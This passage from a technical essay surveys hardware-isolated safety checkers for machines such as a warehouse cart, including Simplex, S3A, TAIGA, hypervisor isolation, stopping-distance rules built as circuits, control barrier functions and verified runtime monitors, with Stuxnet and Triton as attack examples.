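System-Level Simplex, which Bak and colleagues proposed in that paper, moves the decision module and the safety controller to dedicated hardware, in practice an FPGA, and leaves the complex controller on the microprocessor. The FPGA keeps running if the microprocessor crashes.

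The safety controller has to move too, because many machines cannot safely stop. Bak and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by moving its base. If the motor stops, the rod falls. The design tolerated the faults they introduced into the control software and the operating system. They also applied it to a pacemaker, which has to keep stimulating the heart even if its software fails. A cart is an easier case because it is nearly always safe when stationary.

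Decision logic can still be wrong after it is moved to a circuit. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) describes how the team used model checking on the decision logic in an industrial case study. In model checking, a tool explores the states that a design can reach and looks for violations of a rule. The team then generated the hardware code automatically from the checked model, which reduces the risk that an engineer makes a mistake while translating the design into a circuit by hand.

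System-Level Simplex was designed to protect against faults. The same separation helps against attackers, but they are harder to defend against because they will look for a way to overwrite the FPGA's configuration, which a crashing operating system is extremely unlikely to do by accident.

### Stuxnet and S3A

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run factory machinery. Many operators had considered PLCs safe because they were specialised hardware without an internet connection. Mohan and colleagues report that the worm apparently arrived on a USB stick. It replaced parts of the PLC's program and hid the changes from the engineers, whose screens showed normal operation. In one case it ran a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, although the motor's normal range was 807 to 1,210.

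The PLC was a separate device, but the attackers reached it through the computer that engineers used to program it, and could rewrite its program. A checker on a separate device has the same weakness if the main computer can send it new code.

Mohan and colleagues designed S3A, the Secure System Simplex Architecture, in response. It keeps the decision module and safety controller on an FPGA, but also switches to the safety controller when the control program's running time changes. Control programs do nearly the same work in every cycle, so their running time hardly varies, and malware that executes extra instructions makes it longer.

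The 2013 version of *S3A*, by Mohan, Bak and colleagues, describes a prototype with an inverted pendulum. The FPGA reads the pendulum's sensors and passes the readings to an ordinary Linux computer, which returns a motor command 50 times a second. The computer also sends the FPGA a short message when the control program starts, another when it finishes, and more while the processor is idle. Timers on the FPGA check the gaps between these messages. If one arrives too early, too late or not at all, the FPGA switches to its own safety controller. The idle-time messages are meant to stop malware from letting the control program finish normally and then running in the pause before the next cycle.

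Over 100,000 runs, the control program normally took between 13,070 and 14,660 clock cycles, a spread of 0.6 microseconds. The team's conclusion that the FPGA would catch any change of that size seems slightly optimistic. Messages take a varying time to reach the FPGA, so the limits it enforces are wider, from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. A run that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could take 0.8 microseconds longer without setting off the alarm. To imitate malware, the researchers added a loop of pointless arithmetic to the control program. Even with the shortest loop, the program's running time fell outside the normal range.

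The FPGA detected a missing message within 5.7 microseconds. When the researchers tested the plain Simplex check by sending the strongest possible motor command in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest, it took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react (a table in the paper lists 10). The pendulum stayed up in both tests, so its safety did not depend on the extra speed. The timing check is more useful as an alarm, because it can reveal malware that has not yet sent a dangerous command.

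Malware can also evade the timing check, because the processor sends the messages itself and malware that sends them at the right moments looks normal. Mohan and colleagues suggest letting the FPGA read the processor's instruction count directly. They also had to turn off interrupts and one of the processor's cores to get steady timings. Even then, traffic on the connection to the FPGA caused occasional long delays, which could set off false alarms, and each false alarm would stop the cart suddenly.

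A neural network suits the timing check in one respect, since the cart's network performs the same 4,992 multiplications for every command. But the check would miss an attack on the weights, because multiplying by an altered weight takes as long as multiplying by the original. Only the test of the cart's actual speed and distance would catch the effect of the altered weights.

S3A's guarantee depends on several assumptions about people and procedures:

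- Only authorised staff can reach the trusted hardware. Mohan and colleagues compare them to the holder of a private encryption key, whom everyone else has to trust.
- Updates are rare, and trusted engineers make them on site, never remotely.
- Nobody can reconfigure the FPGA while the machine is running. The prototype used an ordinary rewritable FPGA, but for final use the researchers proposed an ASIC, a trusted processor or an FPGA with its programmability turned off.
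- The decision module monitors the quantity that matters. They note that it would have let Stuxnet's commands through if it did not check the motor's frequency.

These assumptions fit a power station better than a warehouse, where an owner of two hundred carts will want to send out retrained networks by radio. That is compatible with S3A as long as the remote updates change only the network, not the checker.

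### TAIGA and its five requirements

The Trustworthy Autonomic Interface Guardian Architecture (TAIGA), developed by a group at Virginia Tech, places a guard between the controller and all its inputs and outputs, including the network connection. Lerner (2015), in *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, compares it to a digital form of mechanical interlock. The guard examines commands regardless of their origin, which matters because a legitimate source may send a harmful command. Mohan and colleagues, for example, mention a former employee in Australia who used stolen radio equipment to send commands to sewage works he had helped install.

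Lerner sets five requirements for any component that a machine's safety relies on:

1. Engineers analyse the source code and the implementation of the whole component.
2. The component has its own hardware for computing, memory and internal communication, and does not call on anything outside itself to do part of its job.
3. It exchanges data with untrusted parts only through isolated hardware queues of limited size.
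4. Nobody can bypass it or turn it off, and it performs only a fixed set of essential services.
5. Nobody can change its critical functions, such as the rule check, without physical access or a provably secure procedure.

The queues in the third requirement guard against buffer overflows, a common kind of attack. Lerner's example is a program that copies incoming text into a space for ten characters without checking its length. Longer text overwrites the memory next to that space, and an attacker can use this to insert instructions. A hardware queue holds a fixed number of bits and has no program next to it to overwrite.

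Lerner tried the design on a small robot that carries cargo between two stations by following lines on the floor. One circuit board ran Linux and the robot's main control program, and accepted commands and new control code over a network. A second board contained the guard, whose rules depended on the stage of the job. For example, the robot's hand had to stay closed while it held cargo. Lerner's team sent malicious override commands while the robot was working, and the guard blocked them all. If a critical command, such as an order to stop, did not arrive in time, the guard switched to a backup controller, which returned the cargo to the station it came from and drove the robot back to its starting place.

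The guard circuit used 247 of the chip's 17,600 lookup tables, and the backup controller used 1,256. The guard and the link between the boards delayed each command by at most about 1.4 microseconds, during which the cart would move less than three thousandths of a millimetre. Engineers can still adjust certain limits remotely, for example to allow for worn parts, but the guard accepts only authenticated values within a fixed range. The team wrote the guard in C, proved properties of the code with a verification tool, and automatically converted the code into a circuit.

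The proofs cover only a small part of what the robot's safety depended on. The guard's board also ran FreeRTOS, a small operating system that read the sensors, moved the motors and sent the guard the current stage of the job. A bug there could have made the guard apply the wrong rule. The design is still an improvement, because FreeRTOS is far smaller than Linux and ran on a different chip from the attackers' target. Lerner also excludes physical attacks on the electronics.

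*Using Heterogeneous Computing to Implement a Trust Isolated Architecture* (2015) describes the pendulum test, in which a Zynq-7000, a chip that combines processors with an FPGA, controlled a rotary pendulum. The researchers simulated two kinds of attack: replacing the controller's program and tampering with messages on the network. The guard monitored the incoming instructions and the pendulum's behaviour and tried to detect trouble before the pendulum became unstable. *A Trusted Autonomic Architecture to Safeguard Cyber-Physical Control Leaf Nodes* (2015), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that the backup controller kept the pendulum stable under these attacks. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how well it would withstand someone determined to get around it.

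Lerner describes detecting trouble early by running a copy of the control program against a simulated machine, faster than real time, to predict what the program will do. *Preemptive Detection of Cyber Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* proposes a simple mathematical model of the machine and a neural network that recognises attacks, both in hardware hidden from the operating software. A neural network is an odd choice for a trusted component because it is hard to verify. It would be reasonable to let it trigger the backup controller early, provided a simple limit still applies when it misses something.

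### Isolation by hypervisor on a shared chip

A second chip adds cost, weight and power use. The main alternative is a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on a chip and divides it among several operating systems. The hypervisor gives each system its own memory and devices, and the chip's memory protection blocks access to anything else. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to separate a neural controller from its checker.

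The first test again used a rotary pendulum. The hypervisor gave three virtual processors to Linux, which ran a control network with 769 weights and biases. It gave one to a small real-time operating system, which ran the checker and the backup controller. Only this second system could access the pendulum's sensors and motor. Linux received the pendulum's state through one message port and returned a command through another.

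The checker reduced the pendulum's angles and speeds to a single number. This number was close to 0 when the pendulum was upright and steady, and reached 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers knew the backup controller could recover. The checker switched to the backup controller at 1 and returned control to the network once the number fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not keep alternating. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network made it less stable, the checker switched to the backup controller in time, and the network later resumed control.

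The test also showed why the checker has to watch for late or missing commands. The control loop allowed 4 milliseconds per cycle. Over 10,000 measurements, sending the state to Linux, running the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest reply arrived only 24 microseconds before the deadline. The checker therefore checked for a new command every 2 milliseconds and could switch to the backup controller if Linux fell behind.

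Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their guarantee, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. To close it, the checker should predict the next state and test that. They left the prediction out to save time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments. But pushing the pendulum by hand doesn't imitate malware, which would send the worst possible command.

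The second test used a four-wheeled rover with a laser scanner and a camera, driving along a corridor with obstacles. This time the checker's side also ran Linux, because the scanner and motors needed Linux drivers, but it was a reduced version without internet access. The checker's side turned the scanner's three-dimensional measurements into distances, passed these to the network and had sole control of the motors. The network's side had the camera and the wireless connection. Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback handled unsafe behaviour by the neural networks on both machines.

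A small fixed circuit would struggle to process a three-dimensional scan, so the hypervisor has an advantage when the checker needs complicated sensors. It can also shut down a compromised operating system and restore a clean copy. Lerner objects that hypervisors share processors, memory and internal connections between trusted and untrusted software, which violates the second requirement. Lerner adds that a hypervisor in commercial use is probably too complex to verify. Nesti and colleagues partly answer these objections. On the rover, each side had its own processor cores and memory, and their hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. They also mention drones that use seL4, a kernel whose developers have proved that its code meets its specification, so verification is possible for a small enough system.

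Software isolation has a poor record in one closely related case, TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer ARM that runs trusted and untrusted software on the same processor. Lerner cites a flaw that a researcher presented in 2014, in which a number too large for its storage space let an attacker who already controlled the main operating system write to the protected memory. With a separate circuit, the same attacker would have needed a physical connection that could carry the change to that memory.

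| Design | Where the checker runs | What has to work for the check to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Early Simplex | Same processor as the controller | Processor, operating system, middleware, checker program |
| System-Level Simplex and S3A | FPGA | FPGA circuit, its connections to sensors and motors, staff with access to it |
| TAIGA robot | FPGA part of a second chip | Guard circuit, FreeRTOS on the same chip, control of physical access |
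| Hypervisor, pendulum | One virtual processor on the shared chip | Hypervisor, the chip's memory protection, real-time operating system, checker program |
| Hypervisor, rover | Its own processor cores on the shared chip | The same, with Linux as the checker's operating system |

The cart's safety checker should have its own circuit. The rule it enforces needs only one distance and one speed, so the checker would fit on a very small chip. Saving a few dollars is little reason to trust a hypervisor instead. For a car that needs several cameras to recognise a pedestrian, a hypervisor is more reasonable, ideally backed by a simple hardware limit on speed or distance.

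The checker needs its own chip, even though the small FPGA that runs the cart's network has room for it. A retrained network arrives as a new configuration file, and loading that file normally replaces every circuit on the chip, which would include the checker. On a shared chip, the network and the checker would also share a power supply.

### Testing the separation on the cart

A single careless connection can undo the separation between the checker and the controller, even when they are on separate chips. Engineers can check the cart in five steps, each with a pass-or-fail test.

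1. Make the checker the only route to the motors and brakes. Service engineers often like to have a direct line from the main processor to the motor driver for calibration. If that line stays in place, malware can send full throttle through it while the checker examines commands that no longer reach the motors. A shared data bus can have the same effect, since several devices can send messages to the motor driver. Mohan and colleagues describe researchers who used weaknesses in the internal network of a car to disable its brakes and stop its engine, whatever the driver did. To test this step, unplug the checker and send drive commands from the main processor through every available port. The wheels must not turn.

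2. Give the checker its own sensor readings. Suppose the scanner is connected to the main processor, which forwards the distance to the checker. Malware adds 1.5 metres to every reading. At 2 metres per second the checker should brake 2 metres from the wall, but it now brakes when the wall is half a metre away, and the cart hits it at 1.7 metres per second. Reporting half the true speed produces exactly the same crash. The scanner and a wheel sensor should therefore feed the checker directly, and the checker can pass copies to the network, as the FPGA does in S3A. The main processor must not be able to change the scanner's settings either. A second scanner that only the checker uses also protects against a dirty lens or a broken cable. To test this step, park the cart at a measured distance from a wall, make the main processor report false distances and speeds, and confirm that the checker's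 own values remain correct.

3. Give the checker its own clock, power supply and reset line. Software on many processors can slow down the clock to save energy. If the checker uses that clock and waits 30 milliseconds before it treats a missing command as a failure, running the clock at a tenth of its speed stretches the wait to 300 milliseconds, or 60 centimetres of travel. Software can often switch off parts of a circuit board or hold them in reset as well. To test this step, slow down, stop and reset the main processor, then lower its supply voltage and cut it off, while an engineer measures the checker's response time. The response time must not change.

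4. Remove every write path from the controller to the checker. Engineers should list the configuration port, the flash chip that stores the circuit, the debugging connector, any shared memory and every adjustable threshold. Chips that combine a processor with an FPGA need special attention, because the processor often loads the FPGA's circuit at start-up and may be able to load a different one later. To test this step, give a tester full control of the main processor and all the design documents, and ask them to alter the checker. Then restart the cart, compare the checker's stored configuration with the original bit by bit and repeat the braking test, which would also reveal a change that left the stored copy intact.

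5. Make silence lead to a safe state. The cart's network issues 100 commands per second, so the checker can apply the brakes after three missing commands. The cart travels another 6 centimetres in that time, which the safety margin has to include. The checker can fail too, so the brakes should close by spring force and stay open only while the checker supplies current. To test this step, drive the cart at full speed in an open area and cut the command line. Repeat the run with the sensor cable and then with the checker's power supply. The cart must stop within the planned distance every time.

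## Designing a check small enough to build as a circuit

The five tests on the cart show whether anything can bypass the checker, not whether its rule is correct. If the rule makes the cart brake ten centimetres too late, the cart will hit the wall even if the checker is perfectly isolated.

A short rule is easier to get right. *Femto-Containers* (2022), which describes a way to isolate small programs on microcontrollers, has an interpreter and instruction checker that total 500 lines of C, and it gives that size as a reason for attempting a formal proof of them. A circuit can also evaluate a short rule in the same number of clock cycles every time, so engineers know the delay exactly. A short rule seldom needs correcting, and the wall rule changes only if the cart's brakes, motor or sensors do.

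### The stopping distance

The wall rule has so far assumed gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared. Suppose the cart has stronger brakes. It drives at 2 metres per second, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3. Up to 10 milliseconds pass between a sensor reading and the brakes taking hold, including the wait for the next check.

Braking alone still takes v²/(2b), with the braking strength now written *b*. During the delay ε, the network may still be accelerating at its maximum, *A*. The cart then covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it has to brake. Adding the two distances gives the formula in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016):

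v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv)

The table also allows for sensor errors that make the speed reading up to 0.05 metres per second too low and the distance reading up to 0.02 metres too high.

| What the rule allows for | Calculation | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | 2² / 8 | 0.500 m |
| Full acceleration during the delay | 0.02015 + 2.03² / 8 | 0.535 m |
| The same, with the speed reading too low | 0.02065 + 2.08² / 8 | 0.5615 m |
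| The same, with the distance reading too high | 0.5615 + 0.02 | 0.5815 m |

Rounded up to the next millimetre, the cart needs 0.582 metres. Rounding down would be a small error in the wrong direction.

The delay and the sensor errors together add about 8 centimetres, but a wrong figure for the brakes can matter much more. If a wet floor limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the cart may need 0.762 metres to stop. A checker that still assumes 4 would brake too late, and the cart could hit the wall at about 1 metre per second. Similarly, if the brakes take 100 milliseconds to respond instead of 10, the distance needed rises from 0.535 metres to 0.876. Engineers should therefore measure both the braking rate and the delay with worn brakes, the heaviest load and the worst floor the cart will meet.

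*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance* also contains a proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera, that a robot never touches a stationary obstacle, even on a curved path, if it accelerates only when it passes this test and otherwise brakes or stays put. The robot's distance from the obstacle stays above v²/(2b) through every cycle, so it can always brake in time. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which an opponent may choose every command and the proof relies only on the test and the fallback. The proof therefore holds even for a sabotaged network, as long as the figures for braking, acceleration and delay are right.

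### Turning the rule into a circuit

Division takes a large or slow circuit, so the designer removes it by multiplying both sides of the test by 2b, which is 8. With *D* for the distance reading and *V* for the speed reading, the full test is

D − 0.02 > (V + 0.08)²/8 + 0.01·(V + 0.05) + 0.00015

The 0.08 consists of the 0.05 sensor error and the 0.03 that the cart can gain during the delay. Multiplying by 8 and collecting terms leaves

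8D > V·(V + 0.24) + 0.1716

A chip works most easily with whole numbers. If it counts distance in units of 1/1024 metre, written *d*, and speed in units of 1/1024 metre per second, written *s*, the test becomes

8192·d > s·(s + 246) + 179,936

8192 is a power of two, so multiplying by it only requires connecting the wires 13 places over. The circuit needs one multiplier, two adders and a comparator. At 2 metres per second, *s* is 2048, and the smallest distance that passes is 596 units, or 0.582 metres.

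The exact constants, 245.76 and 179,935.6, are rounded up to 246 and 179,936. The circuit rounds distance readings down and speed readings up. A tie counts as a failure, and a missing or impossible reading counts as a distance of zero. Because every rounding makes the test stricter, any reading that passes the integer version also passes the exact one, so the proof also applies to the integer version.

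The designer also has to allow enough bits for the largest possible result. If the right-hand side had only 22 bits, its value at 2 metres per second would not fit and would wrap around to a small number, like a car's odometer passing 99,999. The cart would then pass the test when it was 9 centimetres from the wall. With 15 bits for distance (up to 32 metres) and 12 for speed (up to 4 metres per second), 28 bits are enough.

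The check's 27 input bits allow 134 million combinations. At a million per second, engineers can try them all on the finished chip in a little over two minutes and compare the answers with exact arithmetic on an ordinary computer. The network's 12 readings have 2^96 combinations, which is too many to test this way.

Some machines need a more complicated rule, and designers may then have to choose between a check that needs little computation and one that has been proven safe. Shi and colleagues compare their quadcopter checker with one from an earlier method, which predicts the craft's next state and evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms, some of them fourth powers. Their checker needs two multiplications and a comparison. Across their test systems, their checkers ran 2.2 times faster, used 3.9 times less memory and interfered less often. But the long polynomial is a certificate that the next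 state is safe, while Shi and colleagues tuned their switching threshold by trial runs. Replacing a proven rule with a shorter one is worthwhile only if someone also proves the shorter one.

### Control barrier functions

The wall rule lets the network do anything until the last moment and then brakes hard, which is rough on the boxes. A control barrier function can limit the command gradually instead. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that measures the safety margin, positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. By the definition that Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, use, every safe state must have at least one command that satisfies

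(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

The designer chooses α, an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. When the margin is large, *h* may fall quickly, but it must not fall at the edge of the safe region, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there.

For the cart, a natural choice is h = d − v²/8, where *d* is now the distance in metres. This is the room left over after braking. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration *u*, so *h* changes at the rate −v − v·u/4. With α(h) = 5h, the condition becomes

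−v − v·u/4 + 5·(d − v²/8) ≥ 0

Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

v·(5v + 2u + 8) ≤ 40d

At 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the wall, the network can accelerate freely. At the same speed but 1 metre away, the condition limits its acceleration to 1 metre per second squared. At 0.7 metres it has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and at half a metre it has to brake at 4, the maximum. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it leaves *h* unchanged, so there is always a permissible command. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that a function like *h* typically provides both a test for commands and the information needed to compute a safe replacement.

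This version ignores the delay and assumes that the filter acts continuously, while a chip acts in steps. Brunke, Zhou and Che (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, found that this difference can cause rapid switching or broken limits in states where the command has little influence on *h*. The cart is in such a state when it stands still, because *v* is zero and *u* drops out of the condition. Any command then passes, so a cart parked a tenth of a millimetre from the wall could accelerate at full power and touch the wall before the next check. Brunke and colleagues solve the problem by adding a penalty to the filter's calculation or changing the barrier function, and tested their remedies on a real quadcopter. The integer wall rule avoids the problem by requiring just over 2 centimetres of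 clearance even at a standstill.

### Finding the nearest safe command

When a command fails the condition, the filter usually picks the closest command that passes. Engineers write this as a quadratic program, which minimises the squared difference between the network's command and the final one, subject to the barrier conditions. With one command and one condition, the filter just takes the smaller of the network's acceleration and the limit. If a cart has separate conditions for the wall, the shelves and tipping over, the filter has to adjust drive and steering together, and the usual software finds the answer by repeated approximation.

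That is awkward in a safety check. Mestres and colleagues note that for an aircraft, engineers would have to certify the solver in all possible flight scenarios, and that a solver can miss its deadline or make numerical errors. They derive formulas that replace it. At the best command, some conditions hold exactly and the others have room to spare. If the designer knows which ones hold exactly, they become ordinary equations. For a single condition c + g·u ≤ 0, where *u* and *g* are lists with one entry per command, the answer is

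u = u_net − g·(c + g·u_net)/(g·g)

This formula applies when the network's command u_net breaks the condition. Other combinations of conditions have their own formulas, each valid in one region of states. A circuit could calculate them all at once and select the valid result, but only for a short list of conditions, because three conditions allow up to 8 combinations and ten allow up to 1,024. Mestres and colleagues instead keep using one formula until the machine leaves its region, then call the solver again. Their method saves computing time but still needs the solver, which is hard to certify.

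In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch (2025) computed their filter's answers for every state in advance. They tested the filter on an electric motor that needs a new voltage command every 150 microseconds, where it keeps the currents within limits. Because their model of the motor is linear, the answers could be written as 127 regions, each with a linear formula. While the motor runs, the filter only has to find the right region and apply its formula. This took between 14.5 and 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on the settings, and 28.04 microseconds in the calculated worst case.

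The filter ran as software on a dSPACE 1007, a processor board for control experiments, so designers can't tell from its timing how fast it would run on an FPGA or ASIC. The method should suit a circuit, though, because a circuit can compare the state with many regions at once. Its main drawback for a tamper-resistant checker is that designers have to verify and protect the stored numbers for 127 regions, while the cart's wall rule has two constants and a fixed shift.

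Smooth braking doesn't need that much protection. On the cart, the barrier filter can run next to the control network, where engineers can adjust it freely. When the filter works, the cart slows gently and the wall rule rarely acts, but the wall rule still stops the cart if someone alters the filter.

### Allowing for the filter's own computing time

A filter that takes a while to calculate has another weakness. It reads the state, works out a safe command and applies it slightly later, when the machine has already moved on. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, deal with this by demanding more than the barrier condition strictly requires. The extra margin δ has to satisfy

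δ > (a + b)·T + κ

Here *T* is the computing time and κ is a small reserve. The constant *a* is an upper limit on how quickly the old command, which is still in force, can use up its margin. The constant *b*, which no longer stands for braking strength, is the corresponding limit for the new command.

Ogri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching a target with a *T* of 50 milliseconds. An ordinary filter briefly broke the barrier condition, although the craft stayed inside the safe region. The filter with the extra margin met the condition throughout. A third filter, which calculated a new command only when the margin was running low or the old command fit poorly, also met the condition throughout and needed 142 calculations instead of 2,401. They assume that the filter has access to the exact state and that the computing time has a known limit, and they have not tried the method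 on hardware.

Their figures also show that a slow filter can have little time to spare. The required margin was 0.0144, and the thrusters could guarantee at most 0.0163 everywhere. If the calculation had taken 57 milliseconds instead of 50, no margin would have been large enough. The cart's wall rule takes a few clock cycles, well under a microsecond, leaving nearly all of its 10 milliseconds for the sensors and brakes. There is also no reason to skip calculations, since the logic that decides when to skip them would also have to be verified.

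### Monitors for rules about timing

The wall rule depends only on the present moment. Other useful rules concern the order of events, for example "after the checker orders braking, the speed must start to fall within 50 milliseconds". A circuit for this rule needs a counter that starts when the checker orders braking and a register that holds the previous speed. On the cart, this rule would reveal worn brakes before the wear made the assumed stopping distance wrong.

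Engineers write the rules for a safety check in a specialised language, often a temporal logic, and a compiler turns them into a program or circuit. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions R2U2, a tool that puts these checks on an FPGA and that engineers have integrated into an aircraft.

*Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues, 2020) tests the approach on an emergency braking system. The researchers simulated the car and its sensors, and in the later tests ran the braking controller on a real microcontroller. They wrote the rules in a language called TeSSLa and used it to generate circuits for a Zynq-7000 FPGA. The circuit for one rule used 319 of the chip's 17,600 lookup tables, 316 registers and no multipliers.

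One monitor checked the sensor data and raised an alarm if the relative speed of the car and the obstacle changed by more than 1 metre per second between readings a tenth of a second apart. Another checked the controller's logic, for example whether it moved to stronger braking when the first stage wasn't enough. The researchers falsified the relative speed in two attacks, and only the data monitor detected them, because the controller was responding correctly to the false numbers. When they stopped the controller from moving to stronger braking, only the logic monitor detected the fault.

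The simulated car crashed in that last test even though the monitor worked, because the monitor could only raise an alarm. A monitor protects the car only if its output is connected to the brakes. An attacker can also falsify the speed by 0.9 metres per second at every reading without triggering the data rule. For the tests on the microcontroller, the researchers added instructions to the controller's program to report its internal values, and malware could falsify those reports just as it could falsify S3A's timing messages.

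*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) argues that monitors that can be changed after delivery are desirable for complex safety-critical systems, and a rewritable FPGA makes such changes possible. This is convenient while engineers are still working out the rules, but in a finished checker it gives an attacker a way to replace those rules.

### Proving that the circuit matches its rule

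Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) distinguish validating a monitor from verifying it in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. Validation means checking that the rule expresses what the engineers intended, and verification means checking that the finished code follows the rule. Trying all 134 million inputs is enough to verify the code for the wall rule. This would not work for the braking monitor, whose output also depends on earlier readings, so engineers need a proof that covers every possible history of readings.

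Scott and colleagues built such a proof tool for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot's compiler turns each monitor into a C program. Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken years, so they check each program after the compiler has produced it. The proof works like this:

1. The tool pairs every value that the rule remembers with a place in the program's memory.
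2. It proves that the paired values agree at the start.
3. It assumes that they agree at some step and gives both versions the same new input. It then proves that both raise the same alarms and that the values still agree afterwards.

If the third step holds for every possible state and input, the two versions agree forever. An automatic solver checks this by searching for a counterexample, and a failed proof shows which part doesn't match. The project took just under a year and uncovered several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of the 0 the rule required.

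Their tool handles C programs, but the same reasoning works for a circuit, with registers in place of memory and clock ticks in place of program steps. A chip design goes through more translations, from the rule to a hardware description, then to logic gates and then to the layout, and engineers have to check each one. Pai's comparison of the finished wiring with the intended circuit checks the last translation.

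The arithmetic can also differ between the proof and the machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that proofs about motion use real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor has. A tool called VeriPhy addresses this difference with a chain of further proofs, from the verified model down to machine code. The code checks and corrects an unverified controller, and it also reports when the machine moves differently from the model. This second check is valuable because a proof about the circuit cannot establish physical conditions, such as whether the floor is wet.

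### Rules that depend on recognition

Every rule so far uses quantities that a sensor measures directly. "Keep two metres away from people, but drive right up to the shelves" is different, because the scanner reports how far away something is and not what it is. To enforce this rule, the checker needs a camera and a trained network of its own. (Rules about the meaning of a text or a plan raise the same problem.)

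A checker that uses a neural network to detect people in camera images loses most of the advantages of a small circuit. Nobody can define a person as a formula over pixels, so engineers have no exact rule to prove the network against. They can only measure how often it is wrong on test images, which may not resemble the warehouse. Image networks often have millions of weights. They also need retraining, perhaps when the staff get new jackets, so the designers have to leave a way to update them. If the checker shares a camera with the controller, glare or a misleading poster can cause errors in both at once.

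Even a network that imitates an exact rule weakens the guarantee. Wabersich and colleagues trained one to approximate their barrier function for a simulated car. The exact filter keeps the car inside the safe region, but with the network they can guarantee only that the car ends up in or near it, at a distance that depends on the network's largest error. Their network had two layers of 2,048 units, or about four million weights, and took 5.47 milliseconds per command, compared with 5.95 for the exact calculation. They could estimate the network's error by comparing it with the exact function, but a concept like "person" has no exact function to compare against.

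Supporters of learned checkers can reply that a checker does a much narrower job than the controller. It only has to make one judgement, while the controller has to steer, plan a route and balance speed against comfort. Designers can also make the checker lean towards false alarms, since an unnecessary stop does far less harm than an injury. Two imperfect networks can also be better than one. If the controller drives dangerously in one encounter in a hundred, and the checker misses one person in a hundred, both fail in only one encounter in ten thousand.

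That figure holds only if the two networks fail independently. If both miss people in the same dim corner, the combined failure rate could be as bad as one in a hundred. The reply is convincing only if the checker has a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, and different training data, and engineers have measured how often both networks fail together.

Learning can also have a smaller role that doesn't affect the safety proof. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, keep a fixed barrier function and train a network to choose how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe region. They force the permitted rate to zero at the edge, so the machine stays in the safe region regardless of what the network has learned. They tested this only in simulation. The proof assumes continuous control, so a digital version would also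 need a fixed upper limit on the rate. The method doesn't help with recognising people, because it requires a valid barrier function.

The cart can avoid most of the problem by treating every obstacle as a possible person. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance* includes a second proven rule, for obstacles that may move towards the robot at up to a known speed. It adds the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot stops. With sensor errors included, the cart takes up to 0.53 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.80 metres in that time. The cart would have to start braking 1.38 metres from every obstacle. At 1 metre per second, it needs only 0.60 metres. The rule guarantees that the cart has stopped before anyone walks into it, but the cart has to drive more slowly near the shelves.

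This is the better rule for the fixed circuit. The warehouse can still add a learned detector that slows the cart when it detects someone who might step out from behind a shelf. The detector should be able to lower the speed limit, but not raise it or shorten the stopping distance. If the detector misses a person or someone tampers with it, the cart may not slow down as intended, but the fixed rule still applies.

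## Controlling changes to code, keys and settings

A chip that its manufacturer calls fixed usually has one fixed part and several writable ones. For example, the cart's wall rule can be a permanent circuit and still read its braking figure from a small memory that a service laptop can change. *Designing Secure Systems on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2008), by Huffmire, Brotherton and colleagues, points out that owners can replace the whole circuit on an FPGA any number of times. Most chips also have start-up code, a debug port for factory testing, and a way to load updates, often guarded by a key. Designers can close or guard each of these write paths, but no single protection covers them all.

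### Triton

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Like the checker on the cart, these controllers, made by Schneider Electric under the name Triconex, watch for dangerous conditions and start a shutdown. They are separate devices built for reliability, but the attackers still rewrote their code over the network.

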